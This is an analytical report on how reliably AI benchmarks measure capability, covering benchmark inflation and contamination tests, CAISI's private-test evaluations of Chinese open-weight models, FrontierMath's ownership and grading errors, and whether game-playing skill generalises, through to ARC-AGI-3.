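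Epoch AI found a similar pattern without looking for it. Its analysts used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the one that explains most of the remaining variation, and so on. The listed weights in the first component were all positive and fairly even, as expected of a general factor. The second component had positive weights for benchmarks where a model uses a computer or does office work, and negative weights for video understanding, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. A colleague who saw these weights said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component, which the post's author named "Claudiness", were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

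Claudiness is only borderline significant when compared with components from random data of the same shape. The analysts also had to estimate missing scores from the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model were other Claude models, this could have made the family look more uniform than it is. But the pattern fits what Anthropic has publicly focused on, and a later analysis with a different method gives it some support.

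In that analysis, the difficulties and slopes stay fixed, and the computer re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160. It does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model at 160, but less well elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have had a higher index in software engineering than overall. Their mathematics index has been lower, but the gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general level. (The method can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because it scales every field to rise at the same overall pace.)

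Claude's advantage in software engineering extends across several benchmarks and model generations, so a leak of one test is unlikely to explain it. Both real programming skill and training aimed at coding benchmarks as a group would explain it, and the index can't distinguish between them because they raise the same scores. Other checks, for example altered tasks and stricter graders, are better suited to telling them apart. Image benchmarks have a similar problem, because a high score may not reflect vision if a model can answer the questions without the images.

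### Models with several skill axes

One response to these patterns is to give each model several abilities instead of one. A common version of the formula is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

where $\theta_{mk}$ is model $m$'s ability on axis $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ draws on that ability, and $d_b$ sets the benchmark's difficulty. A model can make up for weakness on one axis with strength on another. Researchers can also rotate the axes without changing any prediction, much as a map remains accurate when someone turns it. The data alone therefore don't determine what the axes mean, and researchers usually choose a rotation that makes them easy to interpret.

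*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits three axes to models' answers to individual questions from six older benchmarks. It calls them quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and misconception resistance, but questions from GSM8K are prominent on the first, HellaSwag on the second and TruthfulQA on the third. Each axis could therefore partly reflect one benchmark's style and format. If so, a model trained on imitations of GSM8K would look strong in "quantitative reasoning" even if it struggled with quantitative problems that looked different.

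*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) covers more subjects and estimates a general trait along with a separate trait for each subject. Most of the subject traits are close to the general one. The clearest exceptions are mathematics and physics at high-school and college level, so a model's overall score is a less reliable guide to its quantitative skill than to its knowledge of most other subjects.

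Krakauer looked for groups of abilities by removing the general factor and correlating what was left of the scores. MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate science) still had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval had one of 0.53. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, mostly because of the arithmetic, although Krakauer interprets them as specialisation that the general factor had masked. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general factor, the remaining parts of each model's scores must nearly cancel out, so their average correlation will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The positive correlations between MATH and GPQA and between GSM8K and HumanEval are better evidence of separate skills, although 19 models are few for estimating ten correlations.

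Krakauer also argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. The general factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The share could also have fallen because of saturation. When models score close to a benchmark's maximum, their ranking depends on small and partly random differences.

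### Direct tests for benchmark optimisation

Ho and colleagues used their index to test whether labs in general inflate their scores. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight AI companies had ever publicly reported a score on it. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from those benchmarks and once from the others. If labs train for the benchmarks they report scores on, or publish only flattering results, the first estimate should be higher.

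The appendix explains how the researchers made the two groups comparable. Benchmarks that no company reports tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine optimised-for benchmarks and ten others. To give the two estimates a shared fixed point, they put one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups. They then repeated the analysis with different anchors to check whether the choice affected the result.

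On average, capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year, although the paper describes it as a sixth of a year. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each anchor. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random groups often differed by at least as much.

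The paper doesn't estimate how large an effect the test could have detected, but the p-values allow a rough calculation. If a difference of 0.12 has a p-value of 0.22, random grouping typically produces differences of about 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted differences in one direction or both. The true difference would have to be about 0.27 to 0.43 units, or six to nine months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The test could therefore easily have missed inflation worth three or four months.

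Sorting benchmarks by whether companies report scores on them also makes the comparison less clear. A company may report a score on a benchmark it didn't train for, and training for one benchmark can raise scores on another that no company reports. GSO-Bench, for example, counts as not optimised-for, but it tests how well models make software run faster, and a lab that trains its models for SWE-bench will probably improve them at GSO-Bench too. The date limit also excludes older benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU, whose questions have had more time to leak.

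Zhang, Jin and colleagues tried a narrower test with two mathematics benchmarks. AIME 2025 consists of problems from a school competition held in February 2025, so models released before then can't have trained on them. MATH-500 is older than all the models in the study. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, they fitted

$$\text{logit}(\text{AIME}_i) = a + b\,\text{logit}(\text{MATH}_i) + \gamma\,\text{After}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

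where each logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer for model $i$, $\text{After}_i$ is 1 for models released after the AIME problems came out and 0 for earlier ones, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The constants $a$ and $b$ describe the usual relationship between the two tests. If leaked problems had raised AIME scores, $\gamma$ should be positive, because later models would do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict.

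With 90 models, $\gamma$ was positive but not significant (p = 0.15), and the researchers say they can't rule out modest contamination. Even a significant result could have reflected later models' additional training in long chains of reasoning rather than contamination, since that training may help more with hard competition problems than with the easier ones in MATH-500. $\gamma$ would be too low if later models had also gained more from leaked MATH-500 questions, because their AIME scores would then look less surprising.

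### What the general factor can hide

If every lab trains for the same benchmarks, all their models' scores rise together, and a method that flags outliers won't flag any of them.

The formula for the index makes this precise. Measure inflation in units of capability, and let $x_{mb}$ be the amount by which model $m$'s result on benchmark $b$ overstates its ability. Any pattern of inflation can be split into three parts:

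$$x_{mb} = u_m + v_b + w_{mb}$$

Here $u_m$ is inflation that a model has on all benchmarks, $v_b$ is inflation that all models have on one benchmark, and $w_{mb}$ is whatever remains. The fit adds $u_m$ to the model's capability and subtracts $v_b$ from the benchmark's difficulty. Only $w_{mb}$ appears in the residuals:

| Who gains, and where | What the fit shows |
| --- | --- |
| One model, on one benchmark | A positive residual |
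| One model, equally on every benchmark | A more capable model |
| Every model, equally on one benchmark | An easier benchmark |

In the worked example, the benchmark had a difficulty of 2.1. If targeted training gave every model an extra 0.3 units on it, the fitted difficulty would be 1.8. The model with a capability of 2.6 would then score 83%, matching the prediction from the fit.

This is a serious problem for the optimised-for test, because the researchers fixed only the anchor's difficulty and estimated the others. If every model had gained equally on the other optimised-for benchmarks, those benchmarks would have appeared easier and the models' estimated capabilities would have barely changed. The test can detect some uneven inflation, but its result is no evidence against inflation that all labs share. The AIME test is better because models from before the competition provide a baseline,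 so it can detect a gain that all later models share, unless they made a matching gain on MATH-500.

If inflation has raised every model's scores equally, a buyer who only wants the best model can still rely on the ranking. But the scores may badly mislead someone who wants to know whether models can do a job without supervision. They may also badly mislead someone who uses the index to measure the pace of progress, if targeted training has grown from year to year.

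Some evidence suggests that the index reflects more than practice on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons, which are based on software tasks outside their 38 benchmarks. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%, across the 18 with enough data. But some of the agreement between the index and the time horizons arises because newer models do better on both. The agreement would also have been just as strong if practice had inflated every model's index score by the same amount.

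Inflation may also differ between groups of labs. According to Epoch AI, the best openly downloadable models have been about four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones on the index since January 2026. The index's makers warn that the true gap could be larger, because there is some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. Doing so across most benchmarks would raise a model's capability estimate rather than produce suspicious residuals. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American closed ones, but says it would be naive to put their success down to overfitting, because they are strong models. He also points out that open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, two less conventional benchmarks. That could be due to targeted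 training on the more popular tests or to a real weakness at unfamiliar tasks.

Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. Adding more benchmarks of the kind labs already train for won't settle whether results generalise. Outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual, though, because they don't know what the models trained on. People are also more likely to notice a new benchmark if the top models do badly on it, so researchers would have to choose the benchmark before anyone has seen the scores for the test to be fair.

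## What do outside evaluators find with tests the lab does not hold?

Some outside evaluators choose their benchmarks before they see any scores and keep some of the questions secret. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office within NIST. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

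### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used nine benchmarks from five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to its suite in advance, so it couldn't drop benchmarks on which DeepSeek did well. Two of the nine were held-out tests:

- PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, gives the model a command-line program and asks for the same program in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new program passes.
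- The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to ARC Prize, has 120 abstract puzzles. "Semi-private" means that a few third parties may have seen them.

On tasks that take many steps, every model used the same simple harness and had the same budget. The budget was 1 million "weighted tokens" on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, gives the formula:

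$$W = \text{output} + 0.23 \times \text{unique input} + 0.02 \times \text{total input}$$

An agent rereads its history at every step, so its total input is usually much larger than its unique input. For example, a model that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 15 million, of which 1 million are unique, uses 730,000 weighted tokens. That is within the PortBench budget but over the SWE-bench one.

CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for mistakes in this setup, it repeated a test DeepSeek had run, GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. V4 scored 90% in CAISI's run, and Codesota (2026), a site that collects benchmark results, lists DeepSeek's figure as 90.1%.

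This is good evidence that CAISI had a working copy of the model. It is weaker evidence about tasks with many steps, since GPQA only requires answering questions. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget. If the harness suited V4 less well than it suited American models, it could also have lowered V4's score on PortBench.

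| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
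| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall rating | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI had technical problems running GPT-5.4 mini on ARC-AGI-2. It also estimated V4's score on the hacking puzzles from only some of them.

### What 460 points mean

The overall ratings come from a simple form of item response theory, in which a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 460 points, so its odds were higher by a factor of

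$$3^{460/200} \approx 12.5$$

If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. If V4 has a 20% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 76% chance. The margin of error on the lead is about 40 points, which makes the factor anywhere from 10 to 16. (The GLM-5.2 report describes the scale as ten times the odds per 400 points, which would make it about 14.)

Odds ratios calculated from the table are much smaller than CAISI's factor of 12. On PortBench, for instance, 78% against 44% is an odds ratio of about 4.5. The figures are consistent because CAISI's factor applies to each task separately, and averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks it. Suppose V4 has a 95% chance of success on half the tasks and a 5% chance on the rest. With 12.5 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would have chances of 99.6% and 40%. The average scores would be 50% for V4 and 70% for GPT-5.5, an odds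 ratio of 2.3.

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree by about 200 points, not 460. DeepSeek's figures put V4 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which CAISI rated 199 points higher, or three times the odds. Nearly all of that difference comes from the first three rows of the table (PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles), where V4 was 14 to 17 percentage points behind. On the other six benchmarks, which are all public, V4 averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%.

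Some of this may be due to the weighting. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning benchmark in the table, so its 120 puzzles may account for as much as a fifth of the rating. DeepSeek also chose its own benchmarks. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing in Chinese, which CAISI's table doesn't test. V4 won 350 of the 527 comparisons of written reports. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about the lag because they want to measure different things.

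### Does the drop on PortBench show overfitting?

V4 scored 74% on the public programming test, SWE-bench Verified, and 44% on the private one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had nearly the same drop, from 73% to 41%. The formula in the section on new test versions gives $D$ = −2 points, meaning that V4 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4 mini, so the comparison does not suggest that V4 was fitted to the public test more than GPT-5.4 mini was.

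The GLM-5.2 report has results for three more models on the same two benchmarks:

| Model | Company | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 73% | 41% | 32 |
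| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 75% | 42% | 34 |

The large drops aren't limited to Chinese models, as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell by 26 points. If a drop on PortBench proved benchmark fitting, it would count against Anthropic too. Opus 4.8 also scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public test but only about 1 point higher on the private one. However, PortBench scores have standard errors of up to 5 points, so the test could have missed a real gain.

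PortBench may simply separate strong models better than SWE-bench Verified does. GPT-5.5 and V4 were 7 points apart on SWE-bench Verified and 34 points apart on PortBench. Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified limit the best models' scores, whereas PortBench gives them more room to pull ahead. Rewriting a whole program in another language requires different skills from fixing one bug, so PortBench is a related task rather than a fresh version of SWE-bench. It also gives partial credit for each test case, which makes a drop in percentage points even harder to interpret.

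The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini doesn't rule out overfitting by DeepSeek either. If GPT-5.4 mini's scores are as uncertain as V4's, the margin of error on $D$ is about 17 points, so V4 could have lost 10 points more than GPT-5.4 mini through overfitting without this comparison showing it. In addition, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could reproduce some of the public test's human fixes, and if GPT-5.4 mini has a similar advantage, the comparison would hide any that V4 has.

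Comparing V4 with Opus 4.6 makes DeepSeek look worse, because the two models scored about the same on public tests and far apart on the private ones. But Claude models tend to be better at software engineering than their general ability would predict, so Opus 4.6 would probably lead on PortBench even if neither company had fitted its models to benchmarks. The mathematics scores are also too close to 100% to show much of a difference.

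CAISI's results therefore have several possible explanations. DeepSeek may have fitted V4 moderately to the benchmarks, it may have chosen favourable benchmarks for its report, or V4 may be weak at long programming tasks. Testing V4 and its rivals on new bugs similar to those in SWE-bench would help to distinguish these explanations.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI repeated the exercise in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

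A public benchmark was enough to cast doubt on Z.ai's claim, even without the secret test. When CAISI ran both models on SWE-bench Verified, which anyone can train for, GLM-5.2 scored 12 points below Opus 4.8. The difference between Z.ai's claim and CAISI's finding must therefore come partly from the choice of benchmarks or the setup.

CAISI made some effort to help GLM-5.2 perform well. On the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai because scores were 5–10% lower without it. It ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to its own users, then reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 to check that compression hadn't hurt performance much.

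CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It had measured an eight-month lag for V4, but with a different suite. CAISI had since dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest benchmarks, and added ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 and V4 were level within the margin of error. Committing to a suite in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing tests after seeing one model's results, but it doesn't make lags from different suites comparable.

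### A government judging foreign rivals

Critics of the DeepSeek evaluation object that American models did best on tests that only the American government can run. They also point out that an evaluator could favour some models without altering a score, by fixing bugs in those models' runs and overlooking bugs in the others'.

CAISI's position gives people a reason to worry about its neutrality. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Under older, stricter rules for its technology evaluations, NIST stayed neutral by testing only the systems that owners submitted, not ones it chose itself. This protects neutrality but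 would let a company avoid scrutiny by not submitting its system.

Several features of CAISI's work make deliberate bias less likely. It published V4's scores on every benchmark, including those where V4 beat Opus 4.6, and it reported that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's report on DeepSeek contrasts DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with a chart of only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 lagged, but the main table includes the rest. Outsiders can't check the advance commitment, because the report doesn't point to a dated public plan.

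The objection about secrecy also doesn't apply to all the unfavourable results. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a nonprofit, and V4 trails Opus 4.6 on it by 17 points, which is more than the margin of error of about 12 points. CAISI describes the hacking-puzzle benchmark as public. Only the PortBench result depends entirely on trusting CAISI, which has promised a detailed description. In the meantime, other researchers could try *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a published benchmark of the same kind. In it, an agent translates a whole code project into another language, and hidden tests check the result through its commands or web interface.

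A second government has reached similar conclusions with its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 narrow cybersecurity evaluations. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6, which CAISI had also matched to GLM-5.2 on cyber skills. UK AISI placed V4 between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and estimated that the two Chinese models lagged by four to seven months. That is slightly less than the eight months CAISI estimated for V4, but UK AISI's estimate covers only cybersecurity.

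UK AISI and CAISI aren't fully independent, since they also work together. Their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than other models because its rating rested on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. It also reported a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. The reports don't explain the change, which shows that an official score for the same model on the same benchmark can move by more than its stated error.

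### Who owns a private test, and whether its answers are right

A private test doesn't protect against overfitting if the lab has the answers. In early 2025, Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and that OpenAI owned them and had access to the solutions. The exception was a set of 50 problems, still being finalised, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

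Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved in the math benchmark, and got it only around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before that announcement. It had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train on them.

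Even if OpenAI kept to the agreement, it could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model or to learn which areas of mathematics needed more training data.

OpenAI's scores were also higher than Epoch AI's. The blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's tests and 11% in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the difference, including a stronger harness, more computing power per problem and a different subset of problems (180 instead of 290). So the difference isn't good evidence that OpenAI exploited its access.

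A better check would compare how OpenAI's models and rivals' models score on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks and on the other 250. But for a model that solves about half the problems, the difference between its two scores would have a margin of error of 15 points, and comparing two companies' models would make that margin larger. A holdout of 50 problems can therefore detect only a very large advantage.

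Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because fewer people see the questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, a figure that finally rose to 42%. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, the June version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

Some errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one of the hardest problems and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2, which had solved it. If correct answers had been marked wrong on every faulty problem, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version.

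Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the new version, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. Anthropic's Fable 5 came first, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. The old version therefore ranked the models reasonably well but understated how much mathematics they could do. Fable 5's lead also suggests that OpenAI's access didn't give OpenAI a decisive advantage, although its models might have scored lower without that access.

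The problems with wrong official answers could be used to test for leakage, because a model that gives the same wrong answer may have seen the solution. Another possible explanation is that models and mathematicians tend to make the same mistakes. Comparing OpenAI's models with others on those problems would help to rule that out.

### What a fair comparison between labs requires

ARC Prize avoids FrontierMath's ownership problem by giving AI labs no privileged access to its private or semi-private puzzles, though it accepts donations from them. Any evaluator comparing labs should follow the same rule, or at least disclose who paid for a test and who has seen which parts of it.

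The evaluator should also choose the comparison models before testing starts and name them in the plan alongside the benchmarks. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU), describes preregistration as approving the experiments and a draft report before setting up the model. On CAISI's two programming tests, V4's drop was 2 points smaller than GPT-5.4 mini's, 11 points larger than Opus 4.6's and 27 points larger than GPT-5.5's. An evaluator who chose the comparison afterwards could therefore present V4 as normal or as badly overfitted. Ideally, the plan would name several models of similar strength from more than one company.

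The guidance says that grading should always be the same for every model, but the choice of prompts and settings depends on the question. Using one harness shows how well the models do under the same conditions, while letting each lab recommend its own gives a better idea of what each model can do. Publishing both results would show whether a lag depends on the harness, as long as the effort settings are also comparable. In ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), a later DeepSeek model scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at maximum effort and 46.0% at low effort. That 15-point difference is almost as large as the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 in CAISI's evaluation.

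Evaluators who adjust prompts for each model must do so on questions that don't count towards the final score. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With a set the size of ARC-AGI-2's, that would leave about 30 puzzles for the final test, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of 18 points. It would be better to tune on public puzzles of the same kind and save all the private ones for the final test.

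Evaluators should also report technical failures separately. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, connection errors affected 8 of them, and Epoch generally counted those as wrong. This could have lowered the model's score by up to 17 percentage points. If the private test is agentic, a check like CAISI's on GPQA should also include a public agentic benchmark, because a setup can work well for single questions and fail during a long task.

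A secret test is better protected from some labs than from others. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's through cloud services, so it sent the PortBench tasks (though not the hidden test cases) outside its servers only when testing the American models. Epoch AI took a similar precaution with DeepSeek-V3.2, using an outside host instead of DeepSeek's own service. It had so many connection errors that it scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems.

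Evaluators could treat every lab alike by having them all submit their models to a sealed environment. NIST announced a voluntary programme of this kind in July 2026, starting with image analysis. But companies may be unwilling to hand over their most valuable models. It would be more practical for CAISI to let a second evaluator, which both CAISI and the tested lab trust, run PortBench and inspect the logs without publishing the tasks.

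## Does skill at one game carry over to others?

Private tests such as PortBench keep their questions hidden, but most cover kinds of work that labs already train for. A newly invented game can test something further from a model's training, because its rules can be unfamiliar to everyone while the winner is still clear.

A strong result at one game can lead people to claim that the learning method is general, so the same program could learn many games from scratch, or that the trained player is general, so it could quickly learn to play a new game well. The method can be general even if the trained player is not.

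### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. It was trained on human games before it played against itself, and its designers had chosen which features of Go to give it as input. AlphaZero (2018) used no human games. It started from the rules and random play, trained a neural network to estimate which moves were promising and who was winning, and used a search to look ahead along the promising moves. This method produced players stronger than the best existing programs in chess, shogi and Go. MuZero (2020) also learned for itself how a game responds to each move, and DeepMind used it on 57 Atari video games as well as the three board games.

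Although the method is general, each trained player could play only one game. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each board game, for about nine hours in chess and 13 days in Go, and a separate MuZero for every game. AlphaZero's Go player couldn't make a chess move because its network had 362 outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing, while the chess network had 4,672.

A single network can play many games if it is trained on all of them. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. This doesn't show how well such a network would play a game it wasn't trained on.

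### Tests that exposed narrow players

Bellemare and colleagues (2013) turned Atari games into a benchmark in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. To guard against overfitting, researchers tuned their methods on five games and then scored them on 50 others. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) also chose their settings on five games. They used the same settings on 49 and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. But they trained a new network from scratch for each game, so the results show how well the method works across games, not whether a network that had learned Pong could play anything else.

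Some AI systems that play a game well have learned so little about it that a small change makes them fail. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky and colleagues trained a neural network on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. When they moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks, the network's score collapsed, though a person would have adjusted within seconds.

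Such failures are partly due to narrow practice. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe and colleagues (2019) built CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, to train players on one set of levels and test them on another. With 100 training levels, players finished nearly all of those levels but only about two-thirds of new ones. The gap was still substantial below 4,000 training levels, and some of it remained at 16,000. The team's later benchmark, Procgen, has 16 games with computer-generated levels. Players overfitted small sets of levels in almost all of them, and some games required as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. These tests used new levels of games the players had practised, not different games.

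A program can also be narrow within a single game if it has played only certain opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. These programs beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, yet played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat them. They won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones, which they then surrounded and captured while KataGo evaluated it as safe. The trick worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without computer help.

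KataGo was strong against normal opponents, but playing against itself had evidently not taught it to judge these rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, which usually found another version of the same ring.

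### ARC-AGI-3

A single trained language model can now attempt any game that someone can describe to it in text. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games mentioned in the first section, tests whether a model can learn a game it has never seen. The model receives a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can take at most seven kinds of action. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers, cultural symbols and similarities to existing games.

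They also compared their own games with each other. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private (for testing models that run on companies' servers) and 55 are fully private. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

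The score depends on how quickly the model learns. For each level it is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in a human baseline and $a$ is the number the model took. A model that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completes the first three at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 40%. A score of 30% could mean that the model solved a few games efficiently or that it solved all of them in 1.8 times as many actions as people.

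ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. But OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. These are later scores on the semi-private games:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
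| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 79% for Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, a December report, gives 81.2%. The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. It lists the adapted scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the Fable figure is probably an adapted score too.

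### What the harness changes

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness, described in the first section, also uses the provider's features to keep the model's private reasoning and a condensed history. Neither harness contains hints about the games, and OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products, so the extra 30 points GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the adapted harness are not a sign of overfitting.

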